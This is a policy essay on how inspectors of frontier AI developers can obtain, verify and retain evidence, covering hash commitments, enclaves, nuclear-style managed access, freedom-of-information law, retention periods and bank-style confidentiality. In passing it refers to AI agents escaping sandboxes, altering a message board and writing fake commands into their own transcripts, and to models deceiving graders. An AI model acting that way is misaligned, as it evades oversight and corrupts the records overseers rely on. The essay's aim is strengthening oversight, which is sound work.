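Banks and their trade groups have developed several variations. SIFMA's *For Examiner Eyes Only* recommends software hosted by the bank, screen-sharing, excerpts and summaries, and access only for examiners who need to know. These protect the bank well, but most of them give it more control over what the examiner sees. With screen-sharing, a bank employee may decide where to scroll. A summary is even weaker evidence, because the examiner has to trust whoever wrote it.

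The inspector needs to search large logs rather than read them. She could send the developer a program that counts, say, how often an agent contacted an outside server, and receive only the total. This protects the passwords and customer data in the logs, as long as she cannot piece them together from the answers to many narrow questions.

A dishonest developer could remove the escape from the log before running the inspector's program, or send back a false number. It would also learn from the program what she suspected. She can catch crude cheating by asking about events she already knows about from other sources. If a search misses an escape that another company has reported, she has grounds to demand the full log.

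Searches on the developer's machines can also go wrong without any dishonesty. In the newspapers' copyright case against OpenAI, the company let the plaintiffs' experts search its training data on two virtual machines it controlled. In November 2024, its engineers erased the experts' results on one of them. OpenAI recovered most of the data but not the original folders and file names, so the experts had to repeat much of their work. The newspapers said they had no reason to think the erasure was deliberate, and OpenAI blamed a change the newspapers had asked for. An inspector should at least be able to keep her own programs and results.

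Kalkar and colleagues suggest giving independent evaluators access through "data vaults", controlled environments that restrict copying and retention. Before testing begins, the evaluator would record what it needs to see, where and for how long. The developer could propose an alternative to any request, and a neutral authority would settle any dispute. Without that authority, a developer that runs the vault could also decide what goes into it, and so withhold whatever it likes.

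### Proving that a log has not changed

A cryptographic commitment is a short code that fixes the contents of a record without revealing them. It uses the same kind of hash that can show whether two copies of a model are identical. Suppose the developer's systems hash each hour's log together with the previous hour's hash:

*h*<sub>*t*</sub> = *H*(*h*<sub>*t*−1</sub>, *r*<sub>*t*</sub>)

Here *r*<sub>*t*</sub> is the log for hour *t*, *H* is the hash function and *h*<sub>*t*</sub> is the resulting code, which the developer immediately sends to the inspector. If someone later changes the log for any hour, the codes recomputed for that hour and every later one will no longer match those the inspector received.

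With a common 32-byte hash, the inspector would hold less than 300 kilobytes of codes for a year of hourly records, and a thief could learn almost nothing from them. The developer needs to add a random number to each record before hashing it. Otherwise someone could guess a short record, such as a password, and check the guess against the code.

The inspector also does not need to see a whole hour's log to check one line of it. If the hashes are arranged in a tree, with each hash combining the two below it, the developer can prove that a record belongs to a log of a million by revealing about 20 hashes, without disclosing the other records.

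Hourly codes held outside the company would have helped after the breach of Hugging Face, when METR and Redwood could not rule out that agents had altered their message board before OpenAI copied it. The codes would have revealed any later change to what the systems had recorded.

A dishonest developer can defeat a hash commitment by writing a false log in the first place. Hashes would also not have exposed the fake commands that OpenAI's agents wrote into their own transcripts. A developer could give different hashes to two inspectors who never compare them, which is a reason to publish the hashes. It could also delete the log, which nobody can reconstruct from its hash. The inspector would then know that something was missing but not what it contained, so the law would have to treat an unexplained loss as a serious violation.

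### Enclaves and chips

A secure enclave is a part of a processor that keeps data hidden even from the computer's owner. In principle, it could solve a problem that remote queries leave open, because the inspector's program could run on the developer's log inside the enclave without either side seeing the other's material. The processor would then sign a statement identifying the program that had run. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, suggest that hardware of this kind could let auditors run sophisticated tests on a model without direct access to its weights.

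The signature proves which program ran, but it doesn't prove that the developer gave the program the right log. The signature would need to be combined with a commitment, so that the enclave could check the log against codes the inspector already held.

The developer also owns the machine, and enclaves are weakest against someone with physical access to it. In 2025, university researchers extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD enclaves by attaching equipment costing less than $1,000 to the memory. With such a key, a dishonest developer could forge the chip's signature. A frontier developer has far better engineers and more money than most attackers, so for now an inspector should treat an enclave as protection against carelessness and snooping, but not against a developer determined to cheat.

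Hardware could also report how a developer uses its chips. Belfield describes one proposal in which an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns only whether the chip is in use, so the developer's data and methods stay private. O'Gara and colleagues discuss chips that could report how much computing a training run used, or which other chips they were connected to.

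These reports would help establish whether the developer is running anything it does not log. But a dishonest developer could use chips that the auditor doesn't know about, rent them abroad through another company, or tamper with the ones it has declared. Belfield therefore suggests that inspectors might visit data centres to look for tampering, and that their findings should match the usage reports. Electricity bills would be a cruder check, since hidden chips still need power.

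None of this is ready for routine use. O'Gara and colleagues list resistance to physical tampering, possibly by states, as an open problem, along with the risk that the reports would reveal trade secrets. Changes to chips also take years to reach data centres. An inspector who starts work in 2027 will mostly have to rely on reading rooms, queries and commitments.

### Managed access in nuclear inspections

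The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has long inspected places whose owners have secrets to protect. Its Additional Protocol, which more than 140 countries have brought into force, lets inspectors visit locations beyond those where a country has declared nuclear material. Under Article 7, the country can ask for "managed access" to protect commercial secrets, physical security or information that would help others build nuclear weapons.

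The country might cover a control panel, clear papers from desks, or forbid photographs but let the inspector wipe surfaces to check for traces of uranium. Its restrictions must not stop the agency from doing what it needs to do to give credible assurance that the location has no undeclared nuclear material or activity.

The same rule would suit AI developers. A developer could hide the names of its servers from an inspector and have some say over how she tested whether a sandbox was sealed, but it could not stop her from finding out. Managed access can also let inspectors take material away. IAEA inspectors, for example, send their swabs to laboratories outside the country.

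A dishonest host can use the time before a visit to clean up. Inspectors normally give at least 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they are already at a nuclear site. In 2003, before it had signed the protocol, Iran delayed sampling at a workshop in Tehran called Kalaye Electric. By the time inspectors could take swabs in August, Iran had substantially renovated the building. The inspectors still found particles of highly enriched uranium.

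Uranium particles are hard to remove completely, but a log may be deleted in seconds without leaving a trace that an inspector can find. Software inspections therefore need other evidence that is hard to erase, and the best candidate is commitments made before anyone announces a visit.

### Records that the government never takes

Leaving records with the developer also affects who else can ask for them. Under the US Freedom of Information Act, anyone may request "agency records", subject to exemptions for trade secrets and certain other information. The Act does not define "agency records", so the Supreme Court had to decide whether they include documents the government could have obtained but didn't.

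In *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), a group of doctors disputed a federally funded study which suggested that a common diabetes drug increased deaths from heart disease. They asked the government for the raw data. The government had the right to take the data from the private researchers but had not done so. The Court ruled against the doctors because the Freedom of Information Act does not cover "records which merely could have been obtained".

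*Department of Justice v. Tax Analysts* (1989) turned this into a two-part test, under which a document is an agency record if the agency created or obtained it and controls it at the time of the request. An agency controls a document that came into its possession in the course of its official duties. The department's files held copies of court decisions in tax cases, so it had to provide them to a publisher that asked for them, even though the publisher could have gone to the courts.

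If an inspector reads the escaped agent's log in a reading room and leaves without a copy, the log is therefore probably not an agency record. Her report usually would be, and so would any notes she puts in the agency's files. If she takes a copy of the log, that copy almost certainly becomes an agency record too, though the agency might still be able to withhold it.

A requester might argue that a log becomes an agency record once an inspector reads it and relies on it. In *Judicial Watch v. Federal Housing Finance Agency* (2011), a federal appeals court considered files belonging to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two mortgage companies that the agency had taken over. The agency legally controlled the files, but the court held that they were not agency records because no official had read or relied on them. An inspector who bases a finding on a log has read it and relied on it. *Forsham* would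 still be a strong answer for the government, since the inspector's agency would never have obtained the log.

The EU's rules on public access similarly cover documents that an institution has drawn up or received and has in its possession, so they would probably not cover a log that Commission officials only view on a developer's system.

Developers may welcome this result, but it is bad for the public. Exemptions already protect most genuine trade secrets in records the government holds. When the government never takes the records, the public also loses access to those that no exemption would cover, such as a routine but embarrassing record showing that staff ignored an alert. Congress can change the rule. In 1998, it partly reversed *Forsham* for research grants by requiring that the public be able to request data from federally funded studies.

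### Can anyone check the inspector?

The doctors in *Forsham* wanted the data because they thought the study was wrong, and they couldn't test its conclusions without it. An inspector who takes no copies creates the same problem for anyone who doubts her findings, including her successor. She may have misread the log or been too lenient with the developer, and they would have no copy of the evidence to check. A congressional committee that asked her agency for the evidence would get only her notes.

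The lack of copies causes the most difficulty when the government wants to act. If the commerce secretary suspended a model and the developer sued, a court would normally judge the decision on the evidence the agency had when it made the decision. An agency with only handwritten notes might well lose, because the developer could say that the inspector had misunderstood a log that only the developer still held.

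Part of the answer is to make the developer preserve exactly what the inspector saw. She would keep a hash of each record, and the developer would have to keep the record itself until any dispute was over. A second inspector could then use the hash to confirm that the record was unchanged, and read it again. Wijk and colleagues' third visit to OpenAI showed how much a return visit can change the findings.

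If the inspector takes no copies, the evidence stays with the developer, which has the most reason to destroy it. A developer facing a ruinous lawsuit might delete a log and accept the penalty rather than produce it. An inspector should therefore copy the few records that prove a serious violation, remove passwords and unrelated details, and keep the copies on a system that is not connected to the agency's email. For most other material in a security inspection, including network diagrams and details of unrepaired flaws, she can usually read the documents in a reading room and keep only a hash of each.

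## How long inspectors may keep what they collect

Lawmakers often use "retention" to mean both how long an inspector may keep copies of the few records that prove a violation and how long the developer must keep the originals. The two periods should usually differ. Inspectors will find little to examine if a developer deletes its logs after 30 days, but an agency that keeps everything for decades risks exposing all of it in a single breach.

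### Keeping, deleting, returning and holding

A retention period can be the minimum time a holder must keep a record or the maximum time it may do so. Nearly all the periods in American AI laws are minimums, and most apply to developers.

Deletion means destroying every copy, including backups, which may hold a file for months after an official has removed it from her computer. An agency can avoid this delay by encrypting each developer's records with a separate key and destroying the key when the retention period ends, which makes every copy unreadable at once.

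Returning records made more sense when they were on paper. Under the FTC Act, a company that handed over documents for an investigation can ask for them back once the case is over, but the commission may keep the copies it made. Returning a digital log usually just gives the developer something it already has, so a promise to return records does little for the developer unless it includes a promise to delete them.

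A legal hold overrides the normal timetable for deletion. In American civil cases, the duty to preserve evidence starts when a party reasonably expects a lawsuit. If the party then destroys electronic records to keep them from the other side, the judge may tell the jury to presume that the records were unfavourable to the party that destroyed them.

Suppose an agent escapes on 1 March and an inspector copies its log on 20 March. Her agency has to delete the copy after 90 days, and the developer has to keep the original for five years. If the company whose server the agent reached sues the agency and the developer in May, both must keep what they have until the case ends.

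### What existing rules require

The table compares the main rules. Some are binding, one is a voluntary code and one is a bill.

| Rule | Who must act | What it covers | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53; New York's RAISE Act | Developer | Text redacted from published safety documents | Five years |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Developer | Redacted text; the full audit report | Five years; as long as a model is deployed, plus five years |
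| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Developer and IVO | Assessment reports and supporting materials | At least five years after the assessment |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Developers that signed | Incident reports; safety and risk records | At least five years; at least ten years |
| EU AI Act, Article 78(2) | Public authorities | Data they have collected | Delete when no longer needed |
| US rules on auditing public companies | Auditor | Audit papers | Seven years |
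| US Federal Records Act | Federal agencies | Federal records | As an approved schedule provides |

The state laws require developers to keep little. SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, lets a developer redact trade secrets and other sensitive passages from the safety documents it publishes, but the developer must keep the unredacted information for five years. The New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026) contains the same rule, which takes effect in January 2027. Neither law specifies when the five years start, though presumably they run from publication.

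Older summaries of the RAISE Act, such as one in the National Law Review, say developers must keep unredacted safety protocols for as long as the model is deployed, plus five years. That longer period comes from the 2025 text, which the legislature has since repealed and replaced, as the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* shows. The 2025 text also required developers to keep test results in enough detail for others to repeat the tests. The new transparency section has no such duty, which is a greater loss to inspectors than the shorter retention period.

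The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires a developer to keep the full audit report "for as long as a frontier model is deployed plus 5 years". This is ambiguous because the audit covers the developer's compliance rather than one model. If "a frontier model" means any of the developer's frontier models, a developer that always has one deployed must keep every audit report indefinitely.

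In Illinois, on the other hand, SB 315 lets the developer restrict the auditor from taking notes or retaining materials, and the audit provisions don't set a period for keeping her working papers. If someone questions her 2028 report in 2030, she may have nothing but the report to support her findings.

Financial auditors work under the opposite rule. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of American listed companies, requires them to keep their papers for seven years after they release their report. The papers must let an experienced auditor with no connection to the audit understand what the original auditors did and concluded, and must include any significant evidence that contradicts those conclusions. Once the auditors have assembled the final file, they may add to it but not remove anything.

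Congress wrote the seven-year period into law in 2002, after the accounting firm Arthur Andersen had shredded papers on its client Enron. As an investigation approached, one of the firm's lawyers had reminded staff of its document policy, and they destroyed papers in the name of following it. The Supreme Court overturned Andersen's conviction in 2005 because the judge had instructed the jury incorrectly. But the case shows that people can use an ordinary deletion policy as an excuse to destroy evidence, so a retention rule also needs a hold that suspends deletion when an investigation is expected.

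In Europe, developers that signed the Code of Practice must keep reports of serious incidents for at least five years and detailed safety and risk records for at least ten, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. A&O Shearman's *EU Artificial Intelligence Office publishes the final version of the GPAI Code* adds that they must keep earlier versions of a model's documentation for at least ten years after the model is released.

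Article 78(2) of the AI Act allows authorities to request only data that is strictly necessary, and requires them to delete it as soon as they no longer need it for the purpose for which they obtained it. This is the clearest duty to delete in any of the AI laws, but it sets no fixed deadline. A developer might argue that the Commission stops needing a log when it finishes an evaluation. The Commission might reply that it needs the log for as long as it could still impose a fine, which could be ten years.

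### What the FRONTIER Act leaves open

The U.S. House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act sets no retention period for officials. The largest developers and their IVOs must keep each full assessment report and its supporting materials for at least five years after the assessment. Nothing requires an IVO to delete anything after that, so an IVO with several clients could hold years of secrets from competing companies.

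The five-year rule also works poorly with reading rooms, because an IVO cannot keep supporting materials that it has only read on a developer's computer. If it relies on the escaped agent's log, it apparently needs a copy, and Commerce may then ask for another copy. The bill's annual auditors, like those in Illinois, may have nothing to keep.

Enforcement is also uneven. An IVO that failed to keep its papers would lose its licence, but the bill's daily penalty for obstructing an IVO does not cover a developer that destroys supporting materials.

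Commerce could fill some of these gaps in the rules the bill requires it to write for processing sensitive information securely. States could do the same for the IVOs they approve. Kalkar and colleagues list a California law, SB 813, under which a state agency will designate IVOs, and a Connecticut pilot that lets the state select up to five. Either state could make a deletion date a condition of approval.

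A larger gap is that none of the American rules in the table requires a developer to keep the record of an agent's run unless the record ends up supporting an assessment. If a developer deleted its logs after 30 days and its IVO reviewed them once every six months, five-sixths of the logs would be gone before each review. Article 19 of the AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to keep automatic logs for at least six months, but it does not cover a frontier developer's internal tests.

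### Why American officials cannot simply delete

The Federal Records Act applies where an AI law has no rule on keeping records. It covers recorded information that an agency makes or receives in its work and that is worth preserving, either as evidence of what the agency did or for its content. Officials may destroy these records only under a schedule approved by the Archivist of the United States, who must publish a notice and let the public comment before approving it. The agency must keep the records until it has an approved schedule. An official who wilfully destroys them can go to prison for up to three years.

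CAISSI therefore cannot promise a developer that it will delete the developer's logs after 90 days unless a schedule allows it. One of the Archivist's general schedules covers "intermediary" records, which officials use only to produce a later record and may destroy when they no longer need them. That schedule might cover a log that an inspector searched without finding anything, but it would not cover a log that proves a violation, because it excludes records that provide evidence for a decision.

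This restriction protects the public from officials who would destroy evidence of their mistakes. A CAISSI official who missed a warning in a log, for example, should not be able to delete the log. But the Act was designed to preserve the government's history, and it gives little weight to the risk that someone will steal a developer's secrets.

Congress can order faster deletion. Since 2004, the FBI has had 24 hours to destroy identifying information on people who pass a background check for a gun purchase, and may keep only the number assigned to the check and its date. Before that, it could keep the records for up to 90 days. In 2002, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined six months under the 90-day rule. It found that the FBI had used the records to start retrieving guns in 235 cases after learning that the buyer should have failed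 the check. The FBI could not have started 228 of those retrievals if the records had been destroyed the next day.

An AI law could require deletion in the same way, but it would have the same problem. Some of the inspectors' mistakes only come to light after an inspection has ended, so a very short retention period would protect developers' secrets but also make those mistakes harder to discover.

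### Why keep records for years

The most concrete reason to keep records for years is enforcement. Under section 2462 of title 28 of the US Code, the government generally has five years to sue for a civil penalty. In *Gabelli v. SEC* (2013), the Supreme Court held that in a fraud case this period starts when the fraud occurs, even if the government discovers it much later. The FRONTIER Act sets no time limit for penalties, so the five-year limit would presumably apply. If a developer hid an agent's escape in March 2027 and an inspector found out in 2031, the attorney general would have until March 2032 to sue and would need logs from 2027 to prove the case.

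This is a good argument for making the developer keep its logs for five years, but a weaker one for letting the inspector keep them, unless she suspects the developer of a serious violation and cannot trust it with the only copy. She may also need her evidence much sooner. If the commerce secretary suspended a model under the FRONTIER Act and the developer asked for a hearing, the secretary would have to hand over all the information behind the decision.

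An inspector can also use old records to compare models. Suppose she wants to know whether a developer's newest model deceives its graders more often than the one from two years earlier. The old scores may come from a weaker grader, but if she still has the original transcripts, she can have the new grader score both models' attempts.

She could instead run the new tests on the old model, if it still exists. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. Storing weights is cheap for a frontier developer. At around $20 a terabyte per month, a thousand one-terabyte checkpoints would cost about $240,000 a year. Protecting them from theft costs more. But rerunning a model shows only what it does in the new test, so an inspector who wants to know what an agent did in 2027 still needs the log.

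Finally, records may be needed to review the inspectors' own work. After Silicon Valley Bank failed, the Federal Reserve could criticise its own examiners because it still had years of their letters and ratings. The FRONTIER Act would let Commerce order a new assessment to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings, which would be difficult without the evidence behind them.

### The break-in at the chemical-security programme

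The U.S. Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) used to inspect chemical plants that terrorists might attack. Plants sent it surveys of their chemicals, security plans and assessments of their weaknesses. They also sent the names, birth dates, citizenship and sometimes passport numbers of people with access to dangerous areas, so that the government could check those people against its list of suspected terrorists.

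The programme's legal authority lapsed on 28 July 2023 because the Senate did not act on an extension that the House had passed almost unanimously. CISA could no longer require plants to submit anything, but it kept the records it already had. Between 23 and 26 January 2024, someone broke into the system that held them through a remote-access device made by Ivanti. Days earlier, CISA had ordered other federal agencies to protect themselves against flaws in Ivanti's devices.

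CISA said that the data was encrypted and that it had found no evidence of theft. But it could not rule out that the intruder had seen the records, and it warned the plants in June 2024. The vetting data at risk went back to December 2015. CISA had not collected contact details for the people vetted, so it had to ask the plants to notify them.

CISA had some reason to keep the vetting data after the programme lapsed. Congress might have revived the programme, and plants would then have had to send everything again. The records law would also have restricted what the agency could destroy. But vetting data from 2015 was of little use to a programme that could no longer vet anyone, and deleting it within 90 days of the lapse would have removed it three months before the break-in.

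An AI inspection law should therefore set a deadline for officials to delete or archive what they hold if their authority lapses. Such a deadline matters even more for the voluntary testing framework under the June 2026 executive order, because a president can revoke an order at any time. The framework is unpublished, so outsiders cannot tell whether it specifies what would happen to developers' records if the order were revoked.

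Outsiders were probably responsible for the break-in, but insiders could also misuse old records. A future administration could search them for something to use against a company it disliked. Rules on use can forbid this, but they depend on later officials obeying them, whereas deleting the records prevents it even if those officials would ignore the rules.

### What a shorter period buys

In an invented example, an agency collects one batch of sensitive records each month. Each year there is a 2% chance that a hacker breaks in and takes everything the agency holds at that moment.

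If the agency keeps each batch for 90 days, it holds about three at any time. If it keeps each for five years, it eventually holds 60. The expected number of batches exposed in a year is

*E* = *p* × *b* × *T*

where *p* is the yearly chance of a breach, *b* is the number of batches collected each year and *T* is the number of years the agency keeps each one. This gives 0.02 × 3 = 0.06 batches a year with the 90-day period and 0.02 × 60 = 1.2 with the five-year period, which is 20 times as many.

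The shorter period does not make a break-in less likely in this example. It reduces how much the hacker gets. The comparison also treats a five-year-old batch as if it were worth as much as a new one, which is often wrong. Passwords change, developers repair flaws, and rivals catch up with secret training methods. If a batch's value to a thief halves every *h* years, the expected loss, measured in new batches, is

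*L* = *p* × *b* × (*h* / ln 2) × (1 − 2<sup>−*T*/*h*</sup>)

With a half-life of six months, the loss is about 0.05 new batches a year for the 90-day period and 0.17 for the five-year period. The gap shrinks from twentyfold to about 3.4-fold because most of the danger comes from recent batches, which both agencies hold.

The result depends heavily on the half-life. If the value halves every two years, as it might for network diagrams, the five-year agency loses about ten times as much. If the value never falls, the gap remains twentyfold.

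The example also assumes that the hacker leaves immediately. The hackers at the bank regulator, the OCC, stayed for about 21 months. In that time, an intruder could take 24 batches from the 90-day agency (three held at the start and 21 that arrived later) and 81 from the five-year agency. Deleting old records helps less against someone who reads new ones as they come in, so an agency also needs to detect intruders quickly.

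The 2% risk is a guess, and nobody has published a good estimate for an AI inspector. But the ratios do not depend on that figure, so a developer and an agency that disagree about how safe the agency's computers are could still agree on the proportion by which a shorter period would reduce the risk.

### The order to keep deleted chats

Keeping records longer at the developer also has drawbacks, some of which have affected ChatGPT's users. In their copyright case against OpenAI, the newspapers argued that users who had asked the chatbot for paywalled articles might be deleting the evidence. On 13 May 2025, Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs it would otherwise delete.

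OpenAI had told users that it would normally erase a deleted chat within 30 days. Under the order, it had to keep such chats until the court said otherwise. The order covered free and paid personal accounts and many business customers who used the API. It did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise or customers whose contracts barred OpenAI from storing their data. OpenAI objected that the order overrode its users' privacy choices, but a district judge upheld it in June.

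OpenAI's duty to save newly deleted chats ended on 26 September 2025, after the two sides reached an agreement. The company still had to keep some of the data it had already saved from the preceding months for the case.

The order was so broad because nobody knew which deleted chats mattered. An inspector often has a better idea of which records matter, since she usually investigates a particular event. After an agent's escape, she could order the developer to preserve one test environment's logs, alerts and network records from a specified two-week period, without including customers' conversations. The hold should expire after, say, 180 days unless she gives a written reason to renew it.

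A narrow hold can miss something, as OpenAI's first selection of transcripts did after the Hugging Face breach. An inspector could start with a wide hold on internal records, which contain few users' secrets, and narrow it once she understands what happened. With customers' conversations, she should do the reverse and start with a small sample.

### Logs and personnel files age differently

An agent's log usually becomes less dangerous with age, for the reasons in the example, but its value to an inspector may last or grow. The log of an escape in 2027 may become important only when a similar escape in 2030 suggests that the developer never fixed the cause.

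An inspector who uses personnel files to check whether a developer reviews access to its weights can finish within weeks and rarely needs the individual files again, but a spy could use them for decades. An engineer's date of birth never changes, and a spy may still be able to use a past debt or a relative abroad to pressure her ten years later. If she moves to another developer, her old file could help a spy reach the new company.

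Federal anti-discrimination rules require private employers to keep many personnel records for only one year after the record is made or the decision it concerns is taken, whichever is later. If someone files a charge, the employer must keep the relevant records until the case is over.

These differences suggest roughly the following periods. They are judgements rather than results, and the exact numbers matter less than how the periods compare.

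| Record | Developer keeps it | Inspector keeps her copy |
|---|---|---|
| Logs of internal agent runs | One year; five years if an incident or inspection involved them | 90 days after the inspection ends, then only a hash |
| Test transcripts and the weights needed to repeat the tests | As long as the model is in use, plus five years | Results and a small sample of transcripts, for five years; no weights |
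| Users' conversations | As its privacy policy provides, unless a narrow hold applies | Only what supports a finding, with identifying details removed |
| Vetting and disciplinary files | As employment law requires | No copy; coded notes until the review of access is closed |
| Interview notes | Not applicable | Five years, with names stored separately and deleted first |
| Proof of a serious violation | Until any case is over | Until any case is over |

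Some technical records are exceptions. If a model explains in a test how to make a dangerous pathogen, the transcript may still be dangerous in 20 years. An inspector should treat it more like a personnel file and leave it with the developer, or with an agency that can store classified material. Some personnel records should be kept longer than usual. If an engineer kept her access to a model's weights for months after leaving a project, and someone used her account to copy them, inspectors should keep the access record until the case is over because it is evidence of a violation.

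The 90 days should run from the end of the inspection, because inspectors often find a reason in the last week to reread an early record. The law would need to define when an inspection ends, for example on the date of the final report. Otherwise an agency could keep an inspection open for years and never have to delete anything.

It is also hard to check that an agency has deleted a record. A developer can prove it kept a log by producing it, but an agency has no equally direct way to prove that no copy of a record remains. The agency can sign a certificate listing what it deleted and when, and its inspector general, the official who audits it from within, can search e-mail and laptops for stray copies. Neither step would reveal whether an official had photographed a screen, so the developer still has to trust the agency to some extent.

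## Confidential findings in bank supervision and financial auditing

An agency that is not allowed to delete a developer's records can still keep them secret. American bank examiners can read almost anything inside a bank, and their agencies keep nearly all of it from the public. The regulator that inspects the auditors of listed companies publishes more, but keeps its broadest criticisms private for at least a year. A law on AI inspections could copy either system.

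### What bank regulators keep secret

Confidential supervisory information (CSI) is what a bank regulator learns or writes when examining a bank. It includes examination reports, ratings, warnings and the bank's replies. The bank generally may not disclose it without the regulator's permission, even to advertise an excellent rating or warn shareholders about a terrible one.

The practice of keeping bank supervisors' findings confidential dates from a time of frequent bank panics, when officials feared that a bad report would start another. Much of the practice has surprisingly little basis in federal law, according to *Are Banking Regulators Special* in Banking Perspectives.

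The firmest protection for confidential findings in bank supervision is Exemption 8 of the Freedom of Information Act. It lets agencies withhold anything "contained in or related to" examination, operating or condition reports that they use to supervise financial institutions. Courts read it broadly. In *Gregory v. FDIC* (1980), a federal appeals court applied it to a bank that had already closed. CAISI could not use this exemption, because an AI developer is not a financial institution.

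Courts have added the bank examination privilege, which protects discussions between examiners and banks from disclosure to people who sue the bank. In a 1992 case over a subpoena to the Comptroller of the Currency, an appeals court reasoned that supervision depends on frequent, informal communication. But the privilege covers opinions and recommendations rather than facts, and a judge can override it for good cause. Shareholders might therefore obtain the figures a bank gave its examiner, but usually not the examiner's opinion of those figures.

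It is a crime for an examiner to disclose the names of a bank's borrowers or the collateral for their loans, under the statute reproduced in OpenJurist's *18 USC 1906*. Regulators have also argued that anyone who leaks confidential supervisory information is stealing government property, even if the bank produced the document.

That theory raises the question of who owns a record that both sides hold. In an example from the OCC's (2026) proposal to revise its secrecy rules, the copy of a business plan that a bank gives its examiner is CSI, but the copy on the bank's own computers is not. Anything the bank writes in response to the examiner's questions is CSI wherever it is kept.

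The same approach would work for the log of an escaped AI agent. The developer could show its original to anyone, the inspector would keep her copy secret, and both would keep her letter about the log secret. If the developer were not free to share the original, it could avoid telling a company about an attack by its agent on that company by saying that the log was now the government's secret.

### Showing lawyers' papers to an inspector

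After an escape, a developer's lawyers might interview staff and write a memo on what went wrong and whether the company broke the law. Attorney-client privilege would normally let the developer withhold that memo from anyone who sued. But a company that voluntarily shows a privileged document to one outsider usually loses the privilege against everyone else.

Most American courts apply this rule even when the outsider is a government agency. K&L Gates cites *In re Pacific Pictures* (2012), in which a federal appeals court rejected "selective waiver", the idea that a company can show privileged papers to the government and still withhold them from others. The decision binds federal courts in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based.

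Under an exception in section 1828(x) of title 12 of the US Code, a bank that gives privileged information to its regulator in the course of supervision keeps the privilege against everyone else. A companion provision lets federal agencies pass such information to one another without waiving the privilege. Lathrop GPM's *Commercial Financial Services Brief* explains that banks would otherwise have to choose between satisfying their regulators and protecting themselves in court.

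An AI developer still has to make that choice. If it showed the memo to CAISSI, the company whose server the agent reached could demand the memo too, and so could California's lawyers in a case like the one against OpenAI. The developer might argue that it had no real choice but to share the memo. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology made a similar argument after giving privileged papers to Defense Department auditors, but a federal appeals court rejected it in 1997 because the university had chosen to become a defence contractor, according to Mondaq's *Disclosure of Privileged Communications and Work Product to Regulators*. The argument would be even weaker for a developer that admits testers or embedded assessors under a voluntary agreement.

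The company's lawyers would therefore probably tell it to refuse. The inspector could still get the log, because privilege does not cover the underlying facts, but she would lose the company's most careful account of why nobody stopped the agent. Developers might also start running every incident review through their lawyers.

Congress could fix this by extending the banks' rule to AI, but it would need to name the right bodies. When the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau opened in 2011, section 1828(x) did not mention it. The bureau had to argue that Congress meant to treat it like older regulators, according to Mondaq's *Dodd-Frank Update CFPB Treatment of Privileged Information*. Congress added it to the statute the next year. An AI law should name IVOs as well as government offices, because a court might not treat a private body as a regulator. States could write their own versions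 for claims under state law. New Hampshire General Court's *Privileges Not Affected by Disclosure* (2013) does this for banks in a single sentence.

Selective waiver lets a company show a friendly official its lawyers' memo on what happened and still withhold it from the people it harmed. This can look unfair, though those people had no right to the memo anyway and could still demand the log. The greater danger is that an official might rely on a flattering memo that no opponent could check. An inspector should use the memo to decide what to look for and base her findings on other evidence.

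A non-waiver rule also leaves open whether the inspector can insist on seeing the memo. Bank regulators have long claimed that they can, and JD Supra's *What's Privilege Got to Do With It* advises that regulators may interview a bank's in-house lawyers in full. *Banking Regulators' Examination Authority Does Not Override Attorney-Client Privilege* argues the opposite. Congress could avoid that dispute in an AI law by protecting any privileged papers a developer chooses to share, but not requiring the developer to share them.

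### Auditors and the officials who inspect them

Financial auditors have a duty to keep their clients' information confidential. The professional code for American accountants forbids an auditor to disclose it without the client's consent, with exceptions such as a valid subpoena. The public mainly sees the auditor's opinion on whether the accounts are fair.

An auditor's duty of confidentiality has limits because investors rely on the audit opinion. In *United States v. Arthur Young* (1984), the Supreme Court called the auditor a "public watchdog" and refused to let her withhold certain papers from the tax authorities. If the auditor of a listed company finds a probable illegal act that is material to the accounts and managers fail to deal with it, she must report to the board, which then has one business day to inform the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). If the board does not,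 she must send the SEC her report by the end of the next business day. The FRONTIER Act would similarly require IVOs to report an imminent catastrophic risk within 72 hours.

The PCAOB inspects auditors. Section 105 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 makes the documents the PCAOB receives or prepares for an inspection confidential and privileged. People who sue an auditor can't get them from the PCAOB, even by showing good cause, which can overcome the bank examination privilege.

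Under Section 104, the PCAOB may criticise how an audit firm controls the quality of its work, for example because partners review audits too late to correct them. It may not publish that criticism if the firm addresses it to the PCAOB's satisfaction within 12 months of the inspection report.

| What officials find | What the public learns |
|---|---|
| Weaknesses in how a bank manages its risks | Usually nothing, unless they lead to a formal enforcement order |
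| A serious fault in one audit | A description of the fault and the name of the audit firm, but not of its client |
| A fault in an audit firm's quality control | Nothing if the firm fixes it within 12 months; otherwise the criticism |
| A possible violation by an auditor, in a contested PCAOB case | Usually nothing until the case ends, then any penalty |

Publication can take much longer than a year. The PCAOB finished its report on its 2007 inspection of Deloitte in May 2008, but did not publish its criticisms of the firm's quality control until October 2011, after concluding that Deloitte had not dealt with all of them in time. Meanwhile, investors had relied on Deloitte's audits for more than three years.

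Contested disciplinary cases cause a more serious delay, because the hearings are private unless the PCAOB finds good cause to open them and the parties agree. Senator Jack Reed, who has proposed opening them, cited a firm that issued 29 more audit reports on public companies while its case was pending. If an AI regulator held such hearings in private, a developer could release several models before customers learned that officials wanted to penalise it.

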